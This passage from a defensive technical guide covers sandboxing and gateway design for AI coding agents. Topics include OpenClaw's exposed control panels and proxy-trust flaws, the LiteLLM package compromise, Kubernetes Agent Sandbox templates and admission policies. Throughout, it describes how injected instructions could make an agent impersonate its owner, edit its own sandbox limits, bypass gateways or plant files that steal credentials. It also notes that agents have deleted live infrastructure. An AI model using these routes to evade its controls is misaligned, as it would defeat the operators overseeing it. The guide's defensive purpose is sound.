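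A company can also leave the login to a proxy in front of the gateway, such as Cloudflare Access. The operator then turns off the gateway's own encryption and sets `allow_unauthenticated_users` to `true`. The gateway then accepts any user request that reaches it, so the proxy has to be the only route to the gateway. NVIDIA's *Gateway Configuration File* calls this setting an "unsafe local-development and trusted-proxy escape hatch" and advises against it for shared and production gateways. Operators can easily forget to block access from the sandboxes. If hostile code in a sandbox reached the gateway's port, it could request a new sandbox with looser rules.

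OpenShell 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, will not start a gateway unless the operator has configured OIDC, client certificates or the gateway's own signed tokens, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. These tokens identify sandboxes rather than people, and NVIDIA still documents the setting that lets users in without a login. The new check probably prevents operators from leaving authentication off by accident, but not from turning it off on purpose.

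### OpenClaw on the public internet

In January 2026, thousands of people made the control interface of OpenClaw reachable from the internet. OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine, where it can read email, manage a calendar and run commands. By default, its gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. For remote access, the documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login on that machine.

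Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 under a week earlier. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable services, searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, which may include servers online only briefly. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* matched page titles and web headers and found over 17,500, 98.6% of them on cloud or hosting services. About 9% of these had the newer title "OpenClaw Control", which the Censys search would have missed.

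All three figures count control pages that strangers could load, a much larger group than agents that strangers could command. Censys found that most instances still required a token. According to a second-hand account by HackingPassion, an earlier search by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 control panels, of which eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest "fell somewhere in between". The number of agents open to takeover was probably far below 21,639, but these counts don't measure it.

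### How a proxy made strangers look local

Some owners were exposed even though they had set up authentication. OpenClaw's gateway trusted connections from its own machine, since it was reasonable to assume they came from the owner. It identified them by their source address, 127.0.0.1 (the loopback address).

If a stranger at 203.0.113.7 connects directly to the gateway, the gateway receives that address and requires a token. But many owners ran a reverse proxy such as nginx on the same machine, often to add encryption. The stranger then connects to nginx, which opens a second connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1. The gateway treated this as a local request and let it in. It could also automatically approve the stranger's device for future access.

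Reverse proxies normally pass on the client's original address in a header called `X-Forwarded-For`. Any client can write that header too, so a service should trust it only when the request comes from a known proxy. OpenClaw had a setting for this, `trustedProxies`, but many owners left it empty. O'Reilly and Steinberger's fix, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, makes the gateway treat a request with forwarding headers as remote if that setting is empty, and log a warning.

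The same assumption caused trouble elsewhere in OpenClaw for months afterwards:

- The part that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, accepted any request from a loopback address without the configured password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) warns that an attacker could use a reverse proxy to inject messages, which gave strangers a direct channel for prompt injection. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026) rates the flaw as medium under one version of the standard severity scale and high under the next.
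- Before version 2026.3.22, filling in `trustedProxies` didn't fully solve the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) describes how a remote attacker could forge a loopback address in the forwarding header and so avoid both the login for one feature and the limit on repeated attempts.
- In another mode, the proxy handles the login and names the user in a header. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) reports that if the proxy ran on the same machine, any other local program that could reach the gateway could send that header itself.

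The last flaw is especially relevant to agents, because an agent that runs commands on that machine is a local program. An injected instruction might have made the agent claim to be its owner. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* reports that version 2026.5.18 rejects such loopback requests unless the operator explicitly allows them. Operators who allow them should also require a header that other programs can't easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy.

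OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* now warns that trusted-proxy authentication depends entirely on the proxy, and recommends it where the proxy is the only path to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Release notes* say that quick setup for new installations on machines without a screen provides a single-use link and an SSH tunnel template instead of a reusable credential. This is safer and gives owners an easier alternative to opening a port to the internet.

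### One tool call, from identity to log

A tool gateway does similar checks for the agent's own requests. agentgateway and Docker's MCP Gateway are two open-source examples. *How to inspect, test, and debug MCP servers in Red Hat OpenShift* (Lawton, 2026) describes Red Hat's gateway, which provides a single managed entry point for tool traffic and left preview with version 1.5 of Red Hat Connectivity Link.

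Suppose the agent has fixed the test and wants to open a pull request through GitHub's MCP server. The harness sends a message that names the tool, `create_pull_request`, and gives the repository, the branches and a title as arguments. A well-configured gateway would then do the following:

1. It checks the caller's token to establish which agent is calling and, if the company uses token exchange, for whom.
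2. It checks that this agent may use this tool. The gateway should also leave forbidden tools out of the list it shows the agent, but it can't rely on that alone, because an agent can call a tool by guessing its name.
3. It compares the arguments with the rule for that tool.
4. It checks how many such calls the agent has made recently. A limit of three pull requests an hour would hardly affect this job, but it would stop an agent stuck in a loop from filing hundreds.
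5. It logs the caller, tool, arguments and decision, then forwards the call with the real GitHub token attached.

The rule for the third step might look like this, in a simplified notation rather than any product's syntax:

```yaml
default: deny
rules:
  - caller: test-fixer
    tool: create_pull_request
    allow_if:
      owner: example-co
      repo: widgets
      base: main
  - caller: test-fixer
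    tool: merge_pull_request
    deny: always
```

The agent can propose a change to the main branch of `widgets`, but it can't open a pull request in any other repository. It would also need a rule that lets it write its changes to its own branch first. The last entry guards against a later edit that allows too much, such as a colleague permitting all pull-request tools at once. Until then it has no effect, because the gateway already refuses anything the file doesn't allow. The safeguard works only if the gateway gives refusals priority over permissions.

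GitHub's token permissions don't separate writing to a branch from merging a pull request, so a token that allows writing also allows merging unless the repository has rules that protect the target branch. A careful team would use both the gateway and branch protection, so that one mistake doesn't let the agent merge its own work.

Argument checks work well only if the arguments make the effect of the call clear. If a tool accepts a shell command or a database query, the gateway would have to work out what that text does. It is easier to replace such a tool with several narrow ones. The agent can also bypass the rule if the outbound proxy lets it reach `api.github.com` and attaches a token there, because it can then merge the pull request without going through the tool gateway.

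### Tool servers that run on the host

MCP supports two ways of connecting to a tool server. A remote server accepts requests over the network, like any web service. A local server is a program that the harness starts, and the two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output.

A program started this way normally runs under the same user account as the harness and can access the same files. If the harness runs on the developer's laptop, the tool server does too, even when the agent's commands run in a microVM. Docker warns about locally registered servers for this reason.

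Suppose an agent runs in a virtual machine and uses a file-reading tool on a server that runs directly on the developer's laptop. If hostile code takes over the agent, it can request the developer's SSH key without breaking out of the virtual machine, because the server opens the file with the developer's permissions and returns its contents. A tool gateway can restrict the file path, but that doesn't help much if the server has a bug of its own. For instance, if the server builds a shell command from its arguments without checking them, an attacker may be able to run any command on the laptop.

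Moving the server into the agent's sandbox would protect the laptop, but the agent could then read whatever credentials the server holds. A separate container is better because it can hold just the one credential and the few files the server needs, and the gateway can be the only program that connects to it. For servers that use standard input and output, the gateway has to start the process, since there is no network connection to intercept. Docker's MCP Gateway runs tool servers in containers for this reason.

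### Keys, budgets and logs for models

The harness also calls a model service, usually with a key that the company pays for. If every agent holds that key, the company can't tell which of them spent the money, and it can't cut one off without changing the key for all of them. A model gateway such as LiteLLM or Envoy AI Gateway holds the provider's key instead. Each team or job authenticates to the gateway with its own credential, and the gateway checks which models that credential allows and how much of its budget remains before forwarding the request.

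Budgets are especially useful for agents because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 100 turns send about 10 million tokens and 200 turns send about 40 million. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but an agent that keeps failing the same test overnight can still run up a large bill. The limit is not exact because the gateway can calculate the full cost of a call only when the reply ends. Several calls in progress at once can exceed the budget unless the gateway reserves the maximum possible cost of each call.

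Gateway logs can record who used which model, and may also contain the full text of each request. For a coding agent, that text includes private source code and any secrets the agent has read. Many teams will need only the caller, model and token counts, and can avoid storing the rest.

OpenShell has a similar function built in. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026), agents call the local address `inference.local`, and a router removes any credentials they supplied before adding the real key. This also stops an injected instruction from leaking data to an attacker's account with the same provider by supplying that account's key. An allowlist alone would permit that leak.

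Some gateways require operators to configure sign-in. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud* describes a self-hosted gateway for Claude Code, with company sign-in and separate model access for each group. The configuration file must include an identity provider, and Anthropic says the gateway checks the whole file at startup, so a malformed file fails immediately rather than at first use.

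General-purpose reverse proxies are adding these functions too. Linuxiac's *Pangolin 1.22 Tunneled Reverse Proxy Adds AI Gateway* (2026) reports that Pangolin's new gateway works with both cloud and self-hosted models. A proxy is more important for self-hosted models, because some popular programs for running them, such as Ollama, have no login by default.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A component that holds a company's model keys is an obvious target. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main index for Python packages, and soon a second. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The project believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its automated build system. According to GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed a token that the attackers used to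 upload their releases.

The malware started automatically, collected credentials and files, and sent them to an outside server. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. When people discussed the attack on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the thread and the owner's account closed it, so FutureSearch suspected that the attackers controlled that account too.

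LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. The longer period is the safer assumption for a team checking its own machines.

The attackers' code ran with the same access as LiteLLM itself, so it could read any provider key available to the program without exploiting a flaw in how LiteLLM handles keys or budgets. GitLab advises anyone who installed and ran either version to treat every credential in that environment as exposed and replace it. That might mean a few personal keys on a developer's laptop, where LiteLLM may only be a library in one project, but on a company's gateway it could mean the keys for every model provider the company uses.

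The gateway's official Docker image was unaffected, because its build used pinned dependencies and did not rely on the compromised packages. Many of the most valuable targets may therefore have escaped. LiteLLM paused releases and published checksums for the versions it had audited. It later said a review of the last 20 versions, which the security firm Veria Labs checked independently, had found no signs of compromise.

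### One checkpoint or several

Critics argue that gateways combine many small risks into one large one. An attacker who compromises a gateway gets every key it holds, and if the gateway crashes, every agent that depends on it stops.

Without a gateway, companies often copy the same key into many places. Suppose 20 sandboxes share a provider key, and each has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. If these risks are independent, the chance that someone steals the key that year is about 18%. Moving the key into a gateway reduces the risk if the gateway's own chance of compromise is lower than 18%. If each sandbox has a separate key, the case for a gateway is weaker, because it has to be safer than an average sandbox to reduce the expected number of stolen keys, and a compromise would still expose all 20 at once. A gateway that runs only reviewed code should be safer than a sandbox that runs whatever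 the agent downloads, but the LiteLLM attack shows that this depends on where the gateway's code comes from.

The easiest protection is pinning, which means fixing the exact version and checksum of each package. An operator who pins packages won't automatically install a malicious release on the day it appears, but won't automatically get security fixes either. An OpenClaw owner who pinned a version from February would still have had the header-forging flaws that were fixed later that spring, so someone has to review new releases and install them promptly.

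Separate gateways for tools and models limit what a single compromise exposes. An attacker who took over the model gateway would get the provider keys, but not the token that grants write access to the company's code. Running two gateways means more software to maintain, which a large company can probably justify more easily than a team of three.

The gateway also needs least privilege. A model gateway needs to contact only a few providers, so an outbound allowlist could have stopped LiteLLM's malware from sending keys to an unfamiliar server. The gateway rarely needs permission to create workloads in the Kubernetes cluster. Spending caps set with each provider would limit the cost of a stolen key.

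For one developer with one agent, a model gateway adds little beyond credential injection. For a company with dozens of agents, it is worth running, preferably apart from the tool gateway. Running a second copy of the gateway and letting jobs fail if both are down is safer than keeping a direct route to the model or to GitHub as a fallback, because a hijacked agent could use that route at any time.

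## Sandboxes and policies declared as code

An engineer who opens a direct route to GitHub during a gateway outage may forget to close it. If people configure the server by hand, the route can stay open for months before anyone notices. Infrastructure-as-code makes forgotten changes like this easier to find, because versioned files record the intended configuration and software can compare them with the live system.

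### From a changed line to a running machine

OpenTofu and Terraform are the best-known tools for this. Suppose a company manages the network rules for the failing-test job with OpenTofu, and the agent needs to reach a second package host.

1. An engineer adds the host to the allowlist file and opens a pull request.
2. A colleague reads the changed line and approves it.
3. OpenTofu makes a plan. It compares the files with the live resources and with its own record of what it created earlier, then lists everything it would create, change or destroy.
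4. OpenTofu applies the plan and updates its record, called the state file.
5. A scheduled job makes a fresh plan every night. If the files haven't changed but the plan lists a difference, someone has altered the live system by hand. Engineers call this drift.

This cycle gives the operator reviewed changes, identical sandboxes and a known state to return to. After a suspected injection, the operator can delete the machine and build a new one from the files, which is quicker and more reliable than searching for whatever the attacker changed.

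Drift detection covers only the resources that the tool manages. OpenTofu would detect a changed firewall rule, but not a doctored copy of Git inside the virtual machine or a server that someone created outside OpenTofu. Rebuilding an agent's sandbox after each job is therefore safer than looking for drift.

### One machine

On a single machine, OpenTofu typically creates the virtual machine and its network, and Ansible then installs and configures the software. An Ansible file lists settings, and running it again corrects any that have changed. Ansible doesn't change anything the file doesn't cover, so a start-up script planted by an injected command would probably remain.

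NixOS is a Linux distribution that builds the whole operating system from configuration files. *Steerability via constraints* describes a setup for one developer in which about 60 lines of NixOS configuration, in two files, define the agent's virtual machine. Each session writes to its own disk layer on top of a shared base image. Deleting that layer removes everything the agent installed or altered on the system disk.

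The virtual machine's own firewall is off, and the host does all the filtering. The host lets the guest obtain a network address, send pings and connect to one proxy port, and drops any traffic the guest tries to send beyond the host. The proxy allows only the sites listed in a text file.

Such rules can easily conflict. A permanent rule blocks the agent from private addresses, but the proxy has a private address too, so a start-up script adds an exception and another script removes it at the end. If the second script never ran, the exception would remain on the host as drift. The 60 lines cover only the guest's operating system. The full project, including its scripts, firewall rules and proxies, has about 1,500 lines. Its developer calls it a prototype and suggests using OpenShell for the virtual machine and network instead.

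### Four objects for a cluster

In Kubernetes, a user submits an object that declares what should exist, and a program called a controller keeps comparing it with what does exist and corrects any difference. Teams can keep these objects in a repository and have another controller, such as Argo CD or Flux, apply every merged change, a practice called GitOps.

Kubernetes' standard objects suit agents poorly. According to Kubernetes, an operator would have to combine three of them to give each agent a lasting name and disk, which becomes unmanageable at scale. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project from the Kubernetes group responsible for application workloads, replaces the three with a single object. It had reached version 1.0.2 by late November 2026.

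| Object | What it declares | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One environment, with a stable name and optional storage | The controller, in most cases |
| SandboxTemplate | The image, runtime, limits and network rules for a kind of sandbox | Platform administrators |
| SandboxWarmPool | How many sandboxes of that kind to keep ready | Platform administrators |
| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox from a pool | The program that starts jobs |

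For the failing test, a small dispatcher takes the job from a queue and creates a claim. The controller assigns the claim a sandbox that is already running, and the pool starts a replacement. Agent Sandbox's documentation recommends one session per sandbox and a dispatcher that never runs untrusted code. It contrasts this design with long-lived workers, which each hold a key and reuse one workspace for every session, so an injection in one job can affect the next.

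Agent Sandbox's *Overview* calls the project "a sandbox orchestrator" that leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata. The first example on that page doesn't specify a runtime, so on most clusters its code would run in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. Red Hat, which distributes its own build, warns that Agent Sandbox alone is not a hardened security boundary. In Red Hat's demonstration, malicious code broke out of a plain sandbox and reached the cluster's secrets, but Kata contained the same code. Red Hat does not explain how the breakout worked, so the demonstration illustrates the risk without showing how likely a breakout is.

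### A hardened template

This template would suit the failing test if the harness runs outside the sandbox. The names, labels and addresses are examples.

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: python-tests
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor             # a second kernel
      automountServiceAccountToken: false  # no Kubernetes token
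      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 1000
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
      - name: tests
        # a digest fixes the exact build; a tag can move
        image: registry.example.com/python-tests@sha256:<digest>
        env:
        - {name: HTTPS_PROXY, value: "http://10.96.0.50:3128"}
        - {name: TMPDIR, value: /workspace}
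        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true     # tools stay unaltered
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 2Gi, ephemeral-storage: 2Gi}
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: work, mountPath: /workspace}
      volumes:
      - name: work
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 1Gi}         # deleted with the pod
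  envVarsInjectionPolicy: Disallowed       # claims can't set variables
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:                               # commands from the harness
    - from:
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: sandbox-router}
    egress:                                # the outbound proxy only
    - to:
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy}
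      ports:
      - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
```

Anyone copying an example manifest needs a version in the first line that their cluster still supports. Podala Narasimha's hardened manifest, published in October 2026, uses `v1alpha1`, which Agent Sandbox removed in release 1.0.0, according to the project's *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide*. Current clusters therefore reject the manifest, though he advises readers to check versions.

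The network rules are the easiest part to leave out, because the template works without them. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, if they are missing, the controller applies a default policy that, like microsandbox's, blocks internal addresses but allows the whole public internet. The documentation calls this default strict, but it does little to protect the project's source code.

The default policy also applies only to sandboxes created from a template. A Sandbox object has no field for network rules, so this controller applies none to a sandbox that someone creates directly, and the pod may also receive a Kubernetes token. The dispatcher should therefore have permission to create claims but not sandboxes.

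Sandboxes and claims also remain until someone deletes them, unless their author sets an expiry time. When a suspended sandbox resumes, the controller builds a new pod but reattaches the old persistent disk, along with anything an attacker left on it. The template above avoids this by using temporary storage.

### Sizing the warm pool

Starting a new pod adds about one second of overhead, according to Kubernetes, and downloading a large image or booting a virtual machine takes longer still. A warm pool of sandboxes that are already running avoids this delay if it holds enough of them to meet demand while replacements start. Agent Sandbox's rule for sizing the pool is to multiply the rate of claims by the time it takes to replace a sandbox.

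Suppose a company starts two jobs a second at its busiest, and replacing a sandbox takes 15 seconds, mostly spent downloading the image. The company needs 2 × 15 = 30 sandboxes in the pool. If it cuts the replacement time to 4 seconds by storing the image on each machine beforehand, it needs only 8. The documentation therefore recommends shortening the replacement time first.

The rule assumes that claims arrive steadily. If 50 jobs arrive at once, 30 get a ready sandbox and the rest wait. A larger pool would handle the burst but would tie up memory the rest of the time, especially with microVMs. Operators can let the pool grow and shrink with demand, and one of the project's examples keeps it between 10 and 100 sandboxes to cap the cost. After an idle period, though, the pool takes one to two minutes to reach full size, and some of the first jobs may start cold.

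Google reports much higher rates. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, say its managed version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds. They don't give the test conditions or the delay for the slowest 10%. The figures describe how quickly the system hands over sandboxes that are already running. Sustaining 300 a second with a 10-second replacement time would take a pool of 3,000 sandboxes, by the sizing rule. Google offers suspended virtual machines as a cheaper reserve for refilling the pool.

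A warm pool can also delay security fixes. If an administrator updates the template to use a patched image, the default setting, `OnReplenish`, leaves waiting sandboxes unchanged until jobs claim them. The busy company above would use up its 30 old sandboxes in 15 seconds, but a team that starts one job an hour would still be running the vulnerable image the next day. The `Recreate` setting replaces waiting sandboxes at once. Neither setting changes sandboxes already in use, so after a serious flaw is found, the operator also has to end the jobs running in them. Changes to the network rules don't have this delay, because one shared policy covers all sandboxes from the template.

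### Refusing a badly configured sandbox

A template helps only those who use it, so administrators who want to enforce the same limits on everyone can write an admission policy, a rule Kubernetes checks before it accepts a new or changed object. The API server, the part of Kubernetes that receives requests to create or change objects, first identifies the caller and checks that the caller's role permits the operation. It then checks the object's contents against the admission policies and saves the object only if it passes all of them.

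Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a ready-made example. Two of its rules, rewritten here in a shorter form, require gVisor and keep sandboxes off the host's network:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.podTemplate.spec.?runtimeClassName.orValue('') == 'gvisor'
  message: Sandboxes must use gVisor
- expression: >-
    !object.spec.podTemplate.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false)
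  message: Sandboxes may not use the host's network
```

If a developer submits a sandbox without a runtime, Kubernetes rejects it and shows the first message. The full policy also forbids mounting the host's files, including the container engine's socket. It checks the short-lived containers that run before the main one too, because someone could otherwise hide a privileged container there.

Because the policy is code, the project can test it. Its test suite sends a real API server one compliant sandbox, which the server accepts, and 17 that each break a rule, which it rejects. The tests don't check whether gVisor itself works. The policy compares only the runtime's name, so an administrator who had pointed `gvisor` at an ordinary container runtime would get no warning.

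The policy has some practical gaps as well:

- It applies to Sandbox objects, so Kubernetes accepts a template that breaks the rules. The refusal comes later, when the controller tries to create a sandbox from it, and appears in the controller's log, where the template's author may not look.
- It doesn't check ordinary pods. Anyone who may create those in the cluster can avoid it.
- Two of its rules require labels specific to Google's Kubernetes service. The template above omits them, so operators on Google's service need to add them, and operators elsewhere need to remove those rules. Kata users have to change the runtime's name too.

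### Stopping an agent from deleting workloads

Some agents manage the cluster itself. Such an agent may need permission to scale a service from three copies to five. Kubernetes roles can grant permission to scale, but can't distinguish scaling to five from scaling to zero, which takes the service offline. Podala Narasimha's admission policy makes that distinction. A shortened version:

```yaml
matchConditions:
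- name: only-agents
  expression: >-
    request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')
validations:
- expression: request.operation != 'DELETE'
  message: Agents may not delete workloads
- expression: >-
    request.operation == 'DELETE' || object.spec.?replicas.orValue(0) > 0
  message: Agents may not scale workloads to zero
```

The admission policy protects against mistakes as well as attacks, since agents with valid credentials have already destroyed live infrastructure. A tool gateway can enforce the same rule earlier and with more context, such as which user made the request. But an agent that steals a Kubernetes token and finds a network route to the API server can bypass the gateway. The admission policy still applies, because the API server evaluates it on every request to change these objects, and the stolen token identifies one of the agents' accounts, which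 the rule covers.

That protection works only if the first condition matches the caller. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents normally act through tool servers, which have separate accounts in another namespace (a named section of the cluster). Policies in this design are supposed to match both kinds of account, but his published example lists only the agents' accounts, so a team that copied it unchanged would leave the usual route unprotected. The rule also doesn't match an agent that impersonates a user, because Kubernetes then passes the user's name to the policy.

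The original accepts a request with no number of copies, while the shortened version counts the missing number as zero. Scaling commands send a small separate object, and Kubernetes may omit the number from that object when it is zero, so the original could let through the request it is meant to stop. The shortened version closes this gap, but a team should still run a real scaling command against a test service before trusting either version.

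An admission policy also does nothing until an administrator binds it to the cluster. The binding determines whether Kubernetes refuses a violation or only records it. With `Audit` alone, the agent could still delete the workload, and Kubernetes would record the violation in the log.

### Interfaces that work across platforms

A company that writes its harness for one sandbox product has to rewrite part of it to switch to another. Several open-source projects now offer more portable interfaces, though they standardise different things.

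| Project | What it standardises | Where sandboxes run | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSandbox | Requests to create a sandbox and work inside it | Docker or Kubernetes | Joined the Agentic AI Foundation |
| OpenKruise Agents | Kubernetes objects, plus E2B's interface | Kubernetes | Version 0.6.0 |
| Agent Substrate | Suspending and resuming sessions on shared workers | Kubernetes | Version 1.0 |
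| OpenShell | Rules for what a sandbox may access | Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or virtual machines | 0.1 releases |

The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) explains that OpenSandbox has two interfaces. One creates, pauses, copies and deletes sandboxes, and the other runs commands and handles files through a small program inside each sandbox. The harness makes the same requests on a laptop with Docker and on a company cluster, but security may differ a great deal between these environments because the server chooses the runtime. The program inside the sandbox also runs alongside hostile code, so the harness shouldn't trust the results that program returns.

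OpenKruise Agents is part of an existing Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, according to CNCF's *OpenKruise Agents v0.6.0* (2026). OpenKruise says the software can save a sandbox's files and its memory, including graphics card memory. Because it supports E2B's interface, a company should be able to move a harness written for E2B onto its own cluster with few changes.

Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* extends the declarative approach to credentials. Administrators declare agent identities and the sources of their credentials as Kubernetes objects, and each claim specifies an identity in an annotation, a short text label. Whoever writes the claim may therefore be choosing which credentials the agent can use, so administrators need a rule that limits which identities each dispatcher can name.

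Agent Substrate uses its own smaller control plane to move agents on and off machines that are already running because, according to Royal and Hockin, millions of very short tool calls would overwhelm the standard Kubernetes control plane. kagent is an open-source tool that manages agents this way, and its *Secure platform for managing AI agents on Kubernetes* says a sleeping agent can wake in as little as 150 milliseconds. Bradstock announced version 1.0 in November 2026. The faster design probably weakens security. If sessions don't pass through the Kubernetes API server as separate objects, an admission policy can check the shared workers but not each session, so Agent Substrate has to enforce per-session limits itself.

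Of the four, OpenShell's YAML policies come closest to describing what the agent may do, because they name the permitted hosts and programs. They complement Agent Sandbox. Red Hat notes that OpenShell can delegate pod creation to Agent Sandbox, so the template can select the kernel while OpenShell's policy controls connections. The team then has to keep two sets of network rules consistent. Podala Narasimha lists such inconsistency among the remaining risks in his own layered design.

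### Copied mistakes and secrets in state files

A mistake in a template shared by 200 sandboxes affects all of them, while a mistake made when setting them up by hand might affect only one. With Agent Sandbox, a faulty new network rule also applies to sandboxes that are already running. Teams can reduce the damage by trying each change on a small pool first. They can also test that the policy blocks what it should, because a test that only checks whether a package installs will pass even if the sandbox can reach the whole internet.

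Defaults spread in the same way, because few people who copy a working template remove permissions that cause no errors. OpenShell denies connections by default, but NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026) explains that its community image comes with a policy that permits Claude Code, package installation and Git operations. Those permissions are convenient for a coding agent, but an agent that only reads documents would get them too.

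OpenTofu and Terraform state files are another weak point because they record the attributes of managed resources, often including generated passwords, in plain text. Marking a value as sensitive hides it on the screen but leaves it in the file. An agent that can make a plan usually needs to read the state, so it can read those passwords too. OpenTofu can encrypt the file to protect it from theft, but an agent that holds the key can still read it. It is better to keep secrets in a separate store and out of the state. NixOS has a related problem, because every user on the machine can normally read the files it builds from the configuration, including any password written there.

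Making a plan is also risky, because OpenTofu files can load plugins and call outside programs that run during the plan. If a company's build system automatically plans every pull request using real cloud credentials, an agent could steal them by opening a pull request, before anyone has read it. The build system should plan an agent's changes only after a person has reviewed them, and with read-only credentials.

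### Keeping the policy away from the agent

An agent that can edit its own limits, or apply an edited copy of them, effectively has none. A team might allow this by accident if, for convenience, it keeps the sandbox template in the same repository as the code and gives the agent a token that can write to the whole repository. If a GitOps controller then applies whatever reaches the main branch, a hijacked agent needs only one careless approval to open its own network access.

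| Files | What the agent may do | Who approves | What applies the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project code and tests | Propose changes | Project maintainers | The project's build system |
| Settings of running services | Propose changes | The operations team | A GitOps controller |
| Sandbox templates, network rules and admission policies | Nothing | The platform team | A separate controller with its own account |

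Separate repositories keep the agent's token away from the policy files. Separate reviewers keep a maintainer who is reviewing a test fix from also approving a new network destination further down the same pull request. Separate rights to apply changes matter most, because an agent whose Kubernetes account has enough permissions could change the live template without touching any repository, or switch an admission policy's binding from blocking violations to only recording them. An administrator can check an account's permissions with `kubectl auth can-i`, which reports whether the account may perform a given operation.

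Podala Narasimha recommends that the platform team control the link between an agent's Kubernetes account and its cloud role, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't give itself a more powerful role by editing an annotation.

The second row of the table has a gap. When someone merges an agent's proposal to scale a service to zero, the GitOps controller makes the change under its own account. The policy against scaling to zero covers only the agents' accounts, so Kubernetes accepts the change. That may be correct, since people sometimes need to shut a service down, but the reviewer is then the only safeguard against an outage proposed by an agent.

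A developer working alone can still keep the policy files outside every folder the agent can write to and apply them from the host under a different account.

Automatic correction can also undo emergency changes. If an engineer manually blocks a compromised agent's network access, a GitOps controller may treat the block as drift and restore the old rule within minutes. The engineer should pause the controller first, or commit the block to the policy repository so the controller enforces it.

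## Returning the agent's work and recording what it did

A company can keep its policy files away from the agent, but it still has to accept the files the agent changed to make a fix, because the fix is the purpose of the job. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent add three lines to `conftest.py`, a file that the Python testing tool pytest loads automatically. When the maintainer accepts the fix and runs the tests on her laptop, those lines send her SSH keys to the attacker, who never had to escape from the sandbox.

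### Files that run later

Docker lists files that run during normal development without anyone deliberately starting them, including Git hooks, build-system configuration, editor tasks, Makefiles and the scripts in `package.json`. Hooks are easy to miss because `git diff` doesn't show files inside `.git`. The list also includes settings for AI tools, which the next agent will read, perhaps in a sandbox that holds a more powerful token.

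If the agent pushes a branch to the project's own repository and opens a pull request, GitHub normally runs the automated workflows as that branch defines them and lets them use the project's secrets. An edited workflow could send those secrets out before the maintainer looks at the fix. By default, GitHub withholds the secrets from pull requests that come from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), so a fork is a safer place for the agent's branch.

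### Three ways to share a workspace

| Method | When changes reach the host | What it keeps out | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable mount | As the agent saves each file | Changes outside the project folder | Everything in the folder, including hooks |
| Private clone | When the developer fetches the agent's branch | Changes inside `.git` | Any file in the branch, including workflows |
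| Checked patch | When a program on the host writes the approved files | Changes inside `.git`, and unapproved changes to listed files | Harmful code in ordinary files |

A writable mount, the default in Docker Sandboxes, is the most convenient option because the developer sees edits immediately. Programs on the host can also read them immediately, so a tool that rebuilds the project after every save could run hostile code within a second, before anyone reviews it.

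If the agent works in a private clone, it can't damage the developer's copy, and its changes reach that copy only when the developer fetches them. Git doesn't copy hooks when it fetches a branch, so any hook the agent plants stays in the clone. But Docker's clone mode still mounts the original folder read-only, so the agent can read anything stored there.

### The fix as a patch, file by file

Tracekit Box uses the third method. It builds the agent's workspace from a read-only copy of the project, without `.git`, and puts an empty writable layer on top. Everything the job changed is in that layer. Suppose the agent has corrected `dates.py`, and an injected instruction has also made it edit `.github/workflows/test.yml`. Ghosh describes how the changes come back:

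1. The maintainer stops the box. Box cuts off the network, works out the differences and saves them on the host as a patch.
2. She reads the patch with `tkbox diff`, then runs `tkbox apply`.
3. Box parses the patch under strict rules and checks that Git reads it the same way. Fuzzing had found a malformed patch that Box took for a new or deleted file and Git took for a change to a file named `dev/null`. Box now refuses such patches.
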